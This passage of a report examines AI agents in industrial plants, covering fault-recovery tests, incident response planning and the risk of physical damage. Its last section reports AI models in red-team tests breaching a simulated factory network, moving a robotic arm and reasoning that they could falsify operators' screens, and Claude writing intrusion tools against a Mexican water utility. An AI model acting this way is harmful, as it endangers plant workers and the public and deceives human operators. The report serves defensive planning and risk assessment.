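The fouled reactor is an example of a good recovery. As deposits build up, the cooling system removes less heat, so its valve opens further. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature keeps rising, and setting a lower target temperature has no effect. The successful proposal cut the inflow instead, so the reaction produced less heat and the plant kept running at lower output.

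GPT-4o-mini failed on the mixing unit in two ways. With the weakened pump, it switched on everything the recovery needed but also the main pump, which the plan had ruled out. With the sensor fault, it sent liquid through the bypass when the normal route still worked. Neither model ever left out a pump or valve that the plan required, so all the errors involved using extra equipment. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the action agent to equipment in the chosen plan, which would make the first error impossible.

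Retries fixed only some mistakes. When the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded every time, after about two retries on average, but GPT-4o-mini's retries never succeeded on the same fault. Telling a model which limit it broke corrects a slip, but a model that has misunderstood the fault tends to propose another plausible action that also fails. If an external check rejects every command the model proposes, the plant depends on its fallback.

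On the reactor, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the fallback took over, even when the plant could have kept operating. A failed run was therefore not an accident, and the success rates measure how often the language models were useful, not how often the whole system was safe.

Several features of the tests favoured the models. The monitoring software identified the fault for them, which is often the hardest part of an operator's job. The simulation could reproduce every fault tested, and Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot check a response to a fault nobody has modelled. In the version of the reactor that accompanies the tutorial, the simulation that checks a proposal also stands in for the plant, so its predictions are guaranteed to be right. A real plant has noisy sensors and worn valves that no simulation matches exactly. The tests also had few runs, and an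 agent that fails one attempt in ten would still succeed ten times out of ten about a third of the time. However, the researchers picked the models for speed and cost, and stronger ones might do better.

Average times per run ranged from 33 to 52 seconds. This is fast enough for a tank that takes minutes to overflow but far too slow for a pressure wave in a pipe. Vyas and colleagues rule out processes that need a response within milliseconds. The tutorial also advises against using a language model where existing rules cover the faults.

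According to the tutorial, the language model never holds "execution authority" because every proposal has to pass the check. But no person has to approve a proposal that passes, so in practice the authority lies with the checking program and with whoever writes its rules and maintains the simulation. The tutorial treats the choice of check as the most consequential design decision. It also calls for a log of every proposal, the information behind it, the verdict and the outcome. Finally, it calls for a fixed version of the model that engineers retest on recorded faults before each update.

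Vyas and colleagues expect the knowledge graph to take more work than any other part of installing such a system, because engineers have to collect each plant's drawings, limits and interlocks, and a person has to review the safety-critical parts. An out-of-date drawing could cause the same error in the language model and the symbolic check, since both use the graph.

### Controllers that run a process continuously

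Learned controllers repeatedly take in measurements and output control actions. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulation, and learns which ones earn the highest score. Unlike language-model agents, these controllers do not read text or choose tools, so an instruction planted in a maintenance ticket has no effect on them, although a false sensor reading does.

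The argument for continuous control begins with the limits of human operators. Vyas and colleagues describe faults with subtle symptoms that change with the state of the plant, alarms that arrive faster than anyone can read them, and expertise that varies from shift to shift. A small disturbance can spread through linked equipment while an operator is still interpreting the evidence. A learned controller can respond to many measurements at once, and it does so in the same way on every shift. Requiring a person to approve each action would remove much of this advantage.

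Vyas and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement-learning controllers optimised chemical reactors and crystallisation, but they consider extensive training, simulation and validation essential before any such controller goes into a plant.

Success with a learned controller would be weak evidence that a language-model agent should have the same freedom. The controller runs one process and can adjust only a fixed set of things. An agent with general tools can attempt actions that nobody listed in advance, and its behaviour can change when the supplier updates the model.

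Learned controllers also remain uncommon in process plants. According to Vyas and colleagues, these controllers need a lot of training data, transfer poorly from one system to another and depend on a carefully designed score. For the water tank, a score that counted only the electricity bill would reward a controller for letting the tank run almost empty. The designer has to add penalties for low levels, valve wear and other problems, and the controller may exploit any omission.

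The boundary between the two technologies may not last. Vyas and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which a language model controlled a building's heating and cooling, receiving sensor readings at each step and replying with an action. It performed about as well as a reinforcement-learning controller. However, buildings warm and cool slowly, and mistakes have mild consequences, such as an uncomfortable office.

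Under continuous control, the controller acts every few seconds, and the supervisor watches the results and takes over when they look wrong. The supervisor must be able to recognize a problem and then run the process manually, perhaps after months without practice, because continuous control gives operators the fewest chances to use their manual skills.

### Where the nine agencies stand

Government guidance falls between limiting agents to advice and allowing them bounded control. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. Its firmest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational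 technology (OT).

The sentence is narrower than a ban on control. The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, so the sentence clearly covers a decision about whether to close the tank's emergency shut-off, but it does not obviously cover a decision to fill the tank before electricity gets expensive. However, an ordinary decision can become a safety decision when conditions change. Slowing the pump in the overflow example was meant only to save energy, but it left operators little time once the inflow doubled.

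In other passages, CISA and ASD's ACSC allow AI to act, telling operators to limit rather than prevent active control without a human in the loop. They urge caution with systems that influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI is changing control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. They also want each AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and ask operators to decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform before that happens.

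The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical limits, so each operator has to decide how much control to give an agent. A plant could follow the guidance and let an agent change setpoints within a threshold without human approval, or it could allow the agent only to make recommendations.

It seems more sensible to limit an agent's control separately for each kind of command than to set one limit for the whole agent. An agent might be free to move the tank's level setpoint between 1.80 and 2.20 metres, since a mistake there develops slowly and operators can reverse it. Changes to alarm limits, control programs or the safety instrumented system are riskier, because a bad one can disable the protection that made the agent's freedom tolerable. For commands in between, the decision depends largely on whether the process safety time is longer than the time an operator needs to notice and correct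 an error.

### How many plants already give AI write access

Some plants have already given AI systems write access. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 37 per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the operational deployments, 26 per cent could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26 per cent, respondents were unsure whether the AI could do so.

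Help Net Security gives no sample size and does not make clear whether the last figure is a share of deployments or of all respondents. The survey counts AI of every kind, so many of the systems may be learned models with a single task rather than agents. Even if all of the 37 per cent had one operational deployment each, write access in 26 per cent of deployments would mean that fewer than 10 per cent of the organisations surveyed had an AI system with write access.

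The survey also has a commercial connection. The events directory GovEvents lists the security company OPSWAT as a sponsor of the webcast that presented the results. SANS's announcement of the webcast, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), lists an OPSWAT marketing director as Hoffman's co-presenter. A security company benefits from alarming figures about attacks, but has less obvious reason to inflate the number of people who do not know how their own systems work.

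The uncertainty may arise because one company can supply the AI platform, another the cloud service and a third the control equipment. Hoffman found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands, so a plant may believe its software only gives advice when the software's account can also write to the control equipment. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports similar uncertainty in another survey, sponsored by two security vendors. Only 11.9 per cent of respondents had formally worked out which of the AI's decisions could have physical effects, impair a safety system or interrupt operations.

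## What an incident response plan for a plant should put first

According to *The Operational Technology Cyber Incident Response Checklist* (Brown, 2025), just over half of organisations have a dedicated incident response plan for their industrial systems, and nearly one in three have no plan at all. Brown works for NCC Group, a security company that sells help with such plans. A plant that gives an agent write access may therefore have to draft its plan almost from scratch, and specialists disagree about what the plan should put first.

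Some want one plan led by the security team, because many plant incidents begin on office computers and divided command slows the response. Others want operations and safety engineers in charge until the process is in a safe state. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed a method in which engineers remove the worst outcomes before any incident, and the response plan covers what remains.

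### One plan under the security team

One argument for security leadership is that an attack on a plant can start on the company's business network. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an intruder who steals passwords on that network and uses them to make industrial control systems shut down or destroy equipment. If the office and the plant have separate plans, one team handles the stolen password while another handles the stopped pump, and hours may pass before anyone connects the two.

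An incident in office systems can also stop a plant without reaching its controllers. Operators may shut the plant down by hand because they have lost billing, production or shipping data, according to *Incident Response for Operational Technology (OT)* (Ennis, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the industrial security company Dragos. The paper's examples of lost production include the American fuel pipeline company Colonial Pipeline and the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro.

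Unlike a fire or a flood, an attacker reacts to what responders do, as Ennis and colleagues note. An operator who closes a valve that an intruder has opened may find it open again a minute later, and this can continue until someone removes the intruder's access. Operators may not suspect an intruder. Brown warns that when equipment fails, operations staff tend to assume a fault and replace the part, which doesn't stop an attack and may make the damage worse.

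The official guidance supports close coordination. Nelson and colleagues accept that a large organisation may have several response teams, but want them to act as one coordinated team with shared information and consistent procedures. Stouffer and colleagues, in NIST's OT guide, also recommend integrating a plant's security programme with the one for office systems.

None of this shows that the security team should command the process. Nelson and colleagues suggest appointing a lead for each incident but do not say which department the lead should come from. They also note that senior leadership may keep the authority to approve drastic actions, such as shutting down a critical service.

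### Operations in command until the process is safe

The main argument for putting operations in charge is that finding the cause of an incident takes too long. *Developing an Operational Technology and Information Technology Incident Response Plan*, which Public Safety Canada wrote with the country's signals intelligence agency and a group made up mostly of energy and mining companies, allows 2 to 5 hours for collecting forensic data and another 2 to 5 hours for analysing it. Responders would therefore need 4 to 10 hours to learn what kind of threat they faced. In the faster overflow example, the tank spills after 6 minutes 40 seconds. Someone has to cut the inflow before then, without knowing whether the agent made a mistake, followed planted instructions or belonged to an attacker, and the operator on shift is probably the only person who can do it.

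Operators and control engineers also know the equipment. NIST notes that control engineers, rather than IT staff, typically manage control networks. It warns that ignoring the differences between IT and control systems can have disastrous consequences. Ennis and colleagues argue that operators must keep ownership of the process, and report that operators hesitate to let remote teams lead a response or reconfigure plant equipment.

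Most hazardous plants already have a chain of command for fires and chemical spills. Many American organisations use the Incident Command System, and British emergency services divide command into gold, silver and bronze levels for strategy, tactics and operations. A security specialist may not be able to enter the site. Brown gives the example of an offshore drilling rig, where a responder needs the right clearances, maritime training and a seat on a helicopter. Public Safety Canada advises giving responders safety training so that they don't put on a hard hat for the first time during an incident.

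Operators can be wrong about whether the process is safe, which is the weakness of this position. If an attacker has frozen the level reading on their screen at 2.00 metres, they may declare a safe state while the tank is still filling. They need security staff to tell them which readings an intruder could have changed, and a way to check the level that doesn't depend on those readings, such as a glass gauge on the side of the tank. A safe state may also be temporary, because an intruder who still has access can disturb the process again. Operations can therefore lead until the process is safe, but only if the security team is already working during that time.

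### Removing the worst outcomes beforehand

Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering method starts from the assumption that a determined attacker will eventually get into the plant's systems. Engineers and managers rank the events that would do the most damage. For each of the worst, they map the equipment, software, suppliers and information involved, and work out how an attacker could cause the event. They then change the plant, preferably by physical means, so that the attack no longer leads to the damage.

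In the overflow example, the tank's inflow can reach 120 cubic metres an hour. An overflow pipe that can carry that much to a safe drain would prevent a spill even if the agent stopped the pump completely, and no command could close the pipe if it had no valve. For the long water pipe, engineers could fit the valve with a gearbox that takes a minute to close it, which would prevent the sudden pressure wave however fast the agent tried to act.

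The laboratory designed the method to counter sabotage, but these physical limits work equally well when the plant's own agent makes a mistake. They also make the response easier. With the overflow pipe in place, operators no longer have to act within 6 minutes 40 seconds, so they have more time to find out what happened before they change anything else.

A plant can't remove every bad outcome this way. The overflow pipe doesn't stop the tank from running empty, and it needs somewhere to send the water. Rebuilding equipment in an existing plant is expensive, and some processes are dangerous because of the materials they contain. The method also depends on engineers anticipating the harmful event. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), NIST's draft guide for manufacturers, likewise says that layered security defences reduce risk but cannot eliminate it, so a manufacturer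 also needs a plan to restore operations.

Engineering therefore comes first in time, but it doesn't settle who should be in charge when something still goes wrong.

### How the Canadian guide divides authority

Public Safety Canada tries to combine the security team's knowledge with that of operations. Its guide is for companies that already have an IT response plan and a general crisis plan, and it sets out seven steps towards a joint plan:

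1. Assemble a team from across the organisation.
2. Review the response plans that already exist.
3. Define what counts as an incident.
4. Decide how the response teams will assemble.
5. Decide how they will communicate.
6. Determine the response actions.
7. Connect the plan to the crisis management plan.

Under such a plan, one incident commander leads a response team of IT and OT specialists. A separate senior team deals with lawyers, insurers, the police and the press. The IT and OT departments maintain the plan together so that neither lets its half go out of date.

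Conflict between the departments is most likely when the security team wants to contain an intruder and operators want to keep the equipment running. If an intruder is using the computer that runs the operators' screens, disconnecting it may stop the intruder, but it also leaves the operators without their usual view of the plant. Public Safety Canada would allow responders to disrupt operations only if there is an imminent threat to the system or to the operators' ability to monitor or control it. The people responsible for the facility should always be present before anyone changes the process, and experienced process engineers should explain the likely effects.

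The guide also advises responders to consider software changes, such as adding a firewall rule or turning off remote desktop access, before physical ones, such as unplugging cables. The exception is disconnection as part of what Public Safety Canada calls a defensible cyber position, an arrangement for isolating operations that the plant has tested in advance. Staff might then run equipment from the small panels mounted on it. Testing matters because isolation can itself be dangerous.

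This gives operations something close to a veto. The arrangement works better for an incident that develops over days than for one that develops over minutes, because gathering the right people at night may take an hour. The guide partly addresses this by asking for a local incident commander who has authority to act if communication with the central team fails. A plant with an agent needs to give the commander the same authority when time is short, even if communication is working.

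It seems most workable to let the operator on shift act immediately on the process and the security team act immediately on office accounts and networks. For actions that affect both, such as cutting the link between the office and the plant, the two departments should agree beforehand on who may take them and when. The amount of discussion the plan allows should depend on the process safety time. An operator shouldn't have to ask anyone before acting on a tank that will overflow in six minutes, but there is time to meet first when a cold store will take six hours to warm up.

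### Comparing an IT plan with a cyber-physical plan

The table compares a typical IT plan, based mainly on Nelson and colleagues, with a plan for incidents that could have physical effects. The cyber-physical column draws mainly on Public Safety Canada and Ennis and colleagues, with some additions for agents. The two kinds of plan overlap because Nelson and colleagues wrote their recommendations for most kinds of organisation.

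| | IT-focused plan | Cyber-physical plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A security alert or a suspected breach of policy | The same, or any unexplained change in equipment or readings |
| First question | Which systems and data has the intruder reached? | Is the process safe, and for how long? |
| Leader | An incident lead, usually from the security team | Operations for the process, security for the investigation |
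| Severity | Importance of the system, effect on business and data, difficulty of recovery | Possible harm to people, the environment and equipment, and the time left to prevent it |
| Permitted containment | Often automatic, such as blocking an account or isolating a computer | Actions that the plant has tested and operations has approved |
| Evidence | Logs, disks and computer memory | The same, plus process data and controller programs, collected without disturbing the process |
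| Test for recovery | Clean systems work normally and their owners confirm it | The same, plus sound equipment, working protection and a stable process |
| Who is informed | Managers, lawyers, customers, regulators and police | The same, plus operators, everyone on site and anyone who depends on the plant or could be hurt by it |

The trigger for incident response is broader in a plant because a physical fault and an attack can look the same. Ennis and colleagues describe a power company whose gas turbine started unexpectedly. Investigators analysed logs, interviewed staff and tested theories on the operators' screens before they found that the cause was an operational problem, not an attack. In another case, from 2022, one company had several problems across separate sites: a controller changed into programming mode, operators lost sight of process values, and controllers failed. The causes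 were hardware failures in controllers more than 20 years old and configuration errors introduced by Windows management software.

These companies might never have started a response if they had waited for proof of an attack, but assuming one could have led them to spend days looking for an intruder who didn't exist. Brown recommends that operations staff consider an attack from the start whenever equipment malfunctions, which is reasonable as long as they also keep considering ordinary faults. If the plan starts because of what the equipment has done, whatever the cause, staff don't have to guess whether there was an attack. The same reasoning supports the first question, since operators can often make a process safe without knowing why it became unsafe.

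The trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. Many sites have no permanent staff, so NIST suggests setting some alarms to sound earlier. If a tank's level can rise one centimetre a minute and the nearest technician is 30 minutes away, the alarm has to sound at least 30 centimetres below the point of overflow, and preferably lower to give the technician time to act.

The plan divides leadership of the response because each decision needs different knowledge. A security analyst can identify which account sent a command, but an operator has to judge whether reversing it is safe. In an office, one security lead can usually make both kinds of decision because restoring an old setting on a mail server doesn't cause physical damage.

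### Grading severity

Nelson and colleagues advise ranking incidents instead of handling them in the order they arrive. The factors they suggest include the importance of the affected system, the effects on its function and data, how far the attacker has got and how easily the organisation can recover. They also want decisions during an incident to account for other risks, including safety and AI.

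Public Safety Canada offers a simpler matrix, which rates an incident by the security level of the zone where it takes place and by its actual or potential impact on the organisation or the public. An incident is minor if both are low, major if only one is high, and critical if both are high.

This matrix could underrate an incident involving an agent. Suppose an agent runs on the business network, in a low-security zone, but has permission to change setpoints in a chemical plant. A wrong setpoint that could injure people would have a high impact, yet the incident would count only as major because of where the agent runs. To correct this, a plant could grade the incident by the most sensitive equipment the agent can write to.

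Nelson and colleagues include time pressure among the factors that determine how quickly to respond. A slow leak of sensitive drawings and a rising tank level might both be serious, but the tank is more urgent. In a plant, the natural measure of time pressure is how much of the process safety time is left.

### Why ordinary containment can disturb a process

Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software contain some threats automatically, for example by quarantining malware or moving an infected computer to an isolated network. In an office, an employee may lose an hour's work to a false alarm. Ennis and colleagues warn that in a plant, software configured to stop programs or isolate computers can harm safety or reliability. Its models for detecting malicious programs also tend to raise more false alarms there. If a false alarm isolates the computer that runs the operators' screens,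 the operators could be unable to see the process they are supposed to keep safe.

Another standard step is scanning, in which investigators send messages to every address on a network and use the replies to identify the devices and their weaknesses. An office computer handles these messages easily, but a controller may have little spare memory or processing power. Public Safety Canada adds that designers often developed industrial protocols for trusted networks, without the ability to handle malformed input. An unexpected message could therefore slow or stop a controller. The guide warns that simply running Nmap, a common free scanner, can have dire consequences.

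Responders can listen to existing traffic without sending anything to the controllers. However, a network switch has to copy the traffic to the monitoring device, and NIST cautions that the copying can affect the OT system's performance. Responders should test their tools on spare equipment before they need them.

Patching, which means installing a correction to faulty software, can also disturb a process. A patch may remove a security weakness but change how the operating system works with the control software, which then loses some of its functions. NIST notes that a patch can introduce a greater risk to safety or production than the one it removes. Plants therefore test patches on offline systems first and install them during planned outages. Some old systems can't be patched because the manufacturer no longer supports them.

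Rebooting a controller interrupts control of the process. Suppose the PLC for a water tank takes two minutes to restart, and the tank's inlet valve closes whenever it loses the PLC's signal. If customers continue to draw 40 litres a second from a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres, the level falls by 4 millimetres a second, or 48 centimetres by the time the PLC is running again. That may be harmless in a water tank, but two minutes without cooling could be serious in a chemical reactor. Some controllers also restart with stored settings that differ from the ones in use before the reboot.

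For these reasons, a plant may have to contain a problem without removing it. Public Safety Canada accepts that removal may have to wait until the next planned outage, with extra monitoring to check that the threat remains contained. Nelson and colleagues recommend considering how long each containment measure will last. Some are emergency workarounds that must be removed within hours, while others are permanent solutions. In a plant, a temporary measure may have to last for months.

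Security teams sometimes delay containment so they can redirect an intruder into a closed environment and watch what the intruder does. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous even on office systems, because the intruder may gain further access. If the intruder or the agent can move equipment, the extra evidence seems unlikely to justify the risk.

### Evidence and recovery

Evidence in a plant includes the history of the physical process. Besides computer logs, Ennis and colleagues use databases of past measurements, sequences of events, operators' notes and diagnostic records from devices. Process data can show, for example, that a valve opened before the tank level rose, which the logs of office computers would not record.

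Public Safety Canada's order for collecting evidence usually starts with the programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Investigators compare the control program's digital fingerprint with that of a saved copy to check whether anyone has recently changed the program. This comparison works only if the plant saved a trustworthy copy before the incident. Investigators then look at the database of past readings, the operators' computers and the records of remote access.

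Ennis and colleagues consider a full forensic examination of a PLC impracticable during an immediate response, because engineers would usually have to remove the controller and get help from its manufacturer, and one plant may have hundreds of controllers. They recommend recording network traffic before an incident, since the recordings can show whether anyone sent a new program to a controller. In their experience, making the plant safe and restoring the process often take precedence over forensic work, most of which happens later.

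A plant needs a stricter test of recovery because a process can run without being safe. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups before use and restored systems before returning them to service, then asking the owners to confirm that everything works. These checks would find a corrupted file, but they might miss a cracked compressor or a disabled alarm.

A plant should test its protection systems before it returns to normal operation, and inspect any equipment that ran outside its limits. In the 2016 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, the CrashOverride malware opened circuit breakers and cut off power. According to Ennis and colleagues, the attack also included an attempt to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line when a fault could damage it. If that attempt had succeeded, operators who restored the power would have been running the lines without that protection. Customers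 would have had electricity again, but the grid would still have been at risk of physical damage.

The list of people to inform is longer because an incident can hurt people who have never used the computer system. Operators and contractors may have to leave an area, and neighbours may have to stay indoors. Residents and other organisations may also depend on what the plant produces, as the residents of Braham depended on its water. Public Safety Canada also recommends other means of communication, such as satellite telephones and radio, in case the incident disables email or the company network. The plan should also exist on paper for the same reason.

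### What an agent adds to the plan

An AI agent is another actor that can send valid commands through an authorised account, so the plan should give operators information about the agent that they can use immediately.

An incident response plan should begin with an inventory of everything the agent can write to. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to keep an inventory of AI components and of other components that rely on them. Incident response also requires a list of each setpoint, operating mode, alarm limit and program that the agent can change, with its normal value. Engineers should find out what the agent can change by testing its account on a copy of the system, because the supplier's description may be wrong. If the agent then misbehaves, the operator can check a short list of values instead of inspecting the whole plant.

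Giving the agent its own account helps operators stop it and investigate what it did. NIST notes that OT systems often use shared accounts, which make unusual behaviour harder to interpret. If the agent shares the operators' account, the logs can't show whether the agent or an operator raised the setpoint, and blocking the account could lock the operators out during an emergency. The clocks also have to agree. If the agent's clock is three minutes ahead of the PLC's, its log may show a command at 02:03 that the PLC received at 02:00, and investigators could conclude that the level started rising before the agent did anything.

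The record of inputs and outputs should include what the agent read, each tool call and reply, any human approval, and the model version. Some of this may exist only in the supplier's cloud service or in the agent's temporary memory. Switching off the agent could erase that memory, so the plant should save the record continuously, somewhere the agent cannot alter it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that cloud contracts cover incident response and audit capabilities. Without such a clause, the plant could have no right to see the evidence, or the supplier could already have deleted it.

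The plan should also name the person who may stop the agent. Nelson and colleagues say a response policy should state which roles have authority to disconnect or shut down technology. If the agent can write to equipment, every shift should have such a person and a deputy, who can act without first calling the supplier or a manager. That person also needs a practical way to stop the agent. NIST suggests labelling remote connection devices so that operations staff can quickly disconnect an unauthorised user, and a plant could label the agent's gateway the same way. CISA and ASD's ACSC want contracts to give the operator control over when AI features can be turned off. The instructions must also include checking the equipment, since stopping the agent doesn't reverse the commands it has already sent.

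The last addition is a procedure for running without the agent. For the water tank, this could fit on half a page. Staff would return the setpoint to 2.00 metres, check that the inlet valve is in automatic mode, and accept a higher electricity bill. If an agent coordinates forty pumps, the procedure has to specify who will take over the scheduling, which pumps matter most and how long the available staff can continue without the agent. It should also specify who may put the agent back into service and what that person must check first, such as whether staff have removed any planted instructions.

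The definition of an incident may need changing too. Public Safety Canada's definition includes unintentional events, which makes it better than one that requires a lack of lawful authority. But the event must still compromise, or attempt to compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or accessibility of a system, network or digital information. An authorised agent that chooses a bad setpoint may not meet that test. A plant can avoid arguing over whether such an event is an incident by starting the plan whenever an agent's command causes a trip, breaks an operating limit or forces an operator to intervene for safety.

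### What the joint guidance leaves to the plant

CISA and ASD's ACSC want the incident response plan to include steps for handling attacks on an AI system and failures of it, including how to bypass or replace the AI. They want such steps in the plant's functional safety procedures too, which explain how people and equipment keep a process from causing physical harm. The agencies reason that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail.

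It is important to update both the cyber response plan and the safety procedures because different people use them. Security staff may never read the safety procedures, and a safety engineer may not open the cyber response plan when there is no sign of an attack. If a plant has updated only its cyber plan, the operator could be left without instructions when an agent makes a mistake that no attacker caused.

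However, the agencies' passage on response plans is only a few sentences long and supplies very little of the procedure. It does not set out who should stop an agent, in what order staff should check its commands, or how they should decide whether it can safely run again. The agencies refer readers to a CISA playbook on collaboration and voluntary information sharing. They have a reason to be brief, because each sector has its own safe states and procedures, and a water company and a steelworks could not use the same shutdown instructions.

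The Canadian guide shows that a general procedure can be useful without prescribing what each plant should do to its equipment. It has no instructions specific to AI agents, but a plant could add them. In step 3, the plant would define an authorised but harmful command as an incident. In step 4, it would add the person who maintains the agent to the response team, and in step 5 it would record the supplier's emergency number. Step 6 would explain how to stop the agent, check what it changed and run the plant without it.

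## How likely an AI agent is to cause physical damage

Specialists disagree about how often AI agents are likely to cause physical damage, mostly because they disagree about what attackers can do. Some argue that few people understand a particular plant well enough to break it, and that this has kept physical damage rare. Others reply that AI models now supply much of the knowledge attackers lacked, and do in minutes what used to take several specialists days.

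The risk from plants' own agents depends on how many plants let agents send commands, how often those commands are wrong, and what stops the wrong ones.

### Why attacks rarely damage equipment

The security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. If the world had only 100,000 plants that an attacker might target, that would be about one attack for every 1,750 plants. The real number of plants is probably much higher, although some victims never report an attack. The count probably also includes attacks that stopped production without breaking anything.

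Attackers try more often than they succeed. One failure was ZionSiphon, the malware for Israeli water plants that deleted itself by mistake. Help Net Security adds that the part that spread it on USB drives worked, but its code for communicating with industrial equipment, which it needed to open a valve, was unfinished. The intruder at the Israeli food producer did succeed, setting valves in a way that destroyed compressors.

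ZionSiphon is weaker evidence for the argument from scarce knowledge than it first appears. The malware deleted itself because of an ordinary programming mistake, which an AI model might well have found. Darktrace, which analysed the malware, believes a working version could have done real damage. But a developer could repair the code with a model's help and still lack knowledge of the process, such as whether a plant's dosing pump can deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine, or what else would prevent such a dose.

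Lack of motive may explain the low numbers as well as lack of knowledge does. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals want money and that hurting people is bad for business. Governments may hold back because they fear retaliation. An AI model that supplies technical knowledge would change little for these groups, but it could matter much more to a small group that wants to cause damage and lacks the skill. Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner worries about this because anyone can now give an AI model public technical drawings and process manuals.

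Some attackers are getting this knowledge in other ways. The industrial security company Dragos found several groups mapping control loops inside plants and copying configuration files and alarm data. According to TechTarget, Dragos concluded that little now stops these groups from using their access to cause physical damage.

### Booz Allen's laboratory test

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting and defence company, tested what AI models could do on realistic plant equipment and published the results on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated testbed in Chantilly, Virginia, that represented a manufacturing plant. The testbed had network zones like those of a working factory and hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a supervisory system, a motor drive and a robotic arm.

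The testers told the models which parts of the network they could use and gave them general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or advanced guidance on industrial equipment. The models achieved all eight of the company's objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. The Greek technology outlet Infocom reports that the model had first mapped the arm's protected zones and limits of movement.

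The test of the supervisory system is perhaps the most relevant to a process plant. A model first edited the wrong version of the operators' display, so nothing changed on the screens. It then found the version in use and took over the display. The model also found that one gateway had authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable logic controller (PLC) the model had identified. An intruder who controlled that gateway would not have to break into each controller separately.

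The model concluded that it could send commands to the controllers while making the operators' screens show false information. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, points out that the model inferred this ability. The test did not show that false process measurements had deceived a real operator.

These results support the claim that AI shortens an attacker's work. The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer might, but one run combined research, troubleshooting and writing attack code. The results show less about whether the models understand the process, because a model can move an arm without knowing which movement would wreck it or spoil a batch of products. PLCBench tested that knowledge more directly by having agents look for harmful settings on simulated processes.

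Booz Allen's results have several limits. The company used two models and has not named them, which makes the test hard for outsiders to repeat. It also chose the objectives and built the testbed, and it sells defences against the kind of attacker it was testing. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* covers one such product, Vellox Labs Guile, which directs an attacker's AI towards decoys. This commercial interest is a reason to want the independent replication that Eurasia Review calls for.

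People also approved every use of a security weakness and every action that could have a physical effect. The approvals may have slowed the models down, so an unsupervised agent could be faster. They also gave people a chance to stop a bad step, so the test can't show how often a model acting alone would have broken equipment by accident or ruined its own attack.

Firewalls and network separation delayed or blocked some of the models' actions, one controller initially refused a stop command, and a local control setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. However, the models often found another method. Booz Allen calls its findings preliminary and acknowledges that the consequences in a real plant would depend on the plant's design, equipment and mechanical safeguards, and on the attacker's access.

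The 16-minute run is probably not typical of a well-defended network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours respectively. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

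The times are not directly comparable because Zero Energy represents a commercial research company rather than a plant, and its objective was different. Still, a security team has far more opportunity to notice an intrusion that takes 15 hours than one that takes 16 minutes. AISI's test had no security team, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

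### The Monterrey water utility

Attackers have already used AI to try to reach a utility's industrial systems. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that Dragos analysed 350 files and other traces, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts.

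Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion and writing tools for it. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for collecting passwords and moving through the office network, and revised it as the attacker reported what had worked. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and produced text in Spanish.

The attacker was looking for data to steal until the network turned out to contain an interface to industrial systems. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude identified the interface as a potentially critical target without specific direction. It then studied the supplier's documentation and prepared lists of default and known passwords. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the interface.

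Jay Deen of Dragos said the AI tools helped an adversary with "no prior objective in OT targeting" to develop a viable route into the utility's operational technology (OT). "Viable" seems too strong, because sound passwords blocked the route. But Claude supplied knowledge that the attacker apparently lacked, by recognising what the interface was and why it mattered. The attack ended before anyone needed to know which pump or valve to change, so it doesn't show whether a model could have supplied that knowledge.

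### Planning an attack and carrying it out

Frenos, another security company, tested whether models could plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests on 10 unnamed models, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. The best foreign one reached 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent.

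Frenos gave the models information about their targets. An attacker would normally have to find out which controllers a plant uses and how they connect, and some of that information would be wrong. The models also sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have.

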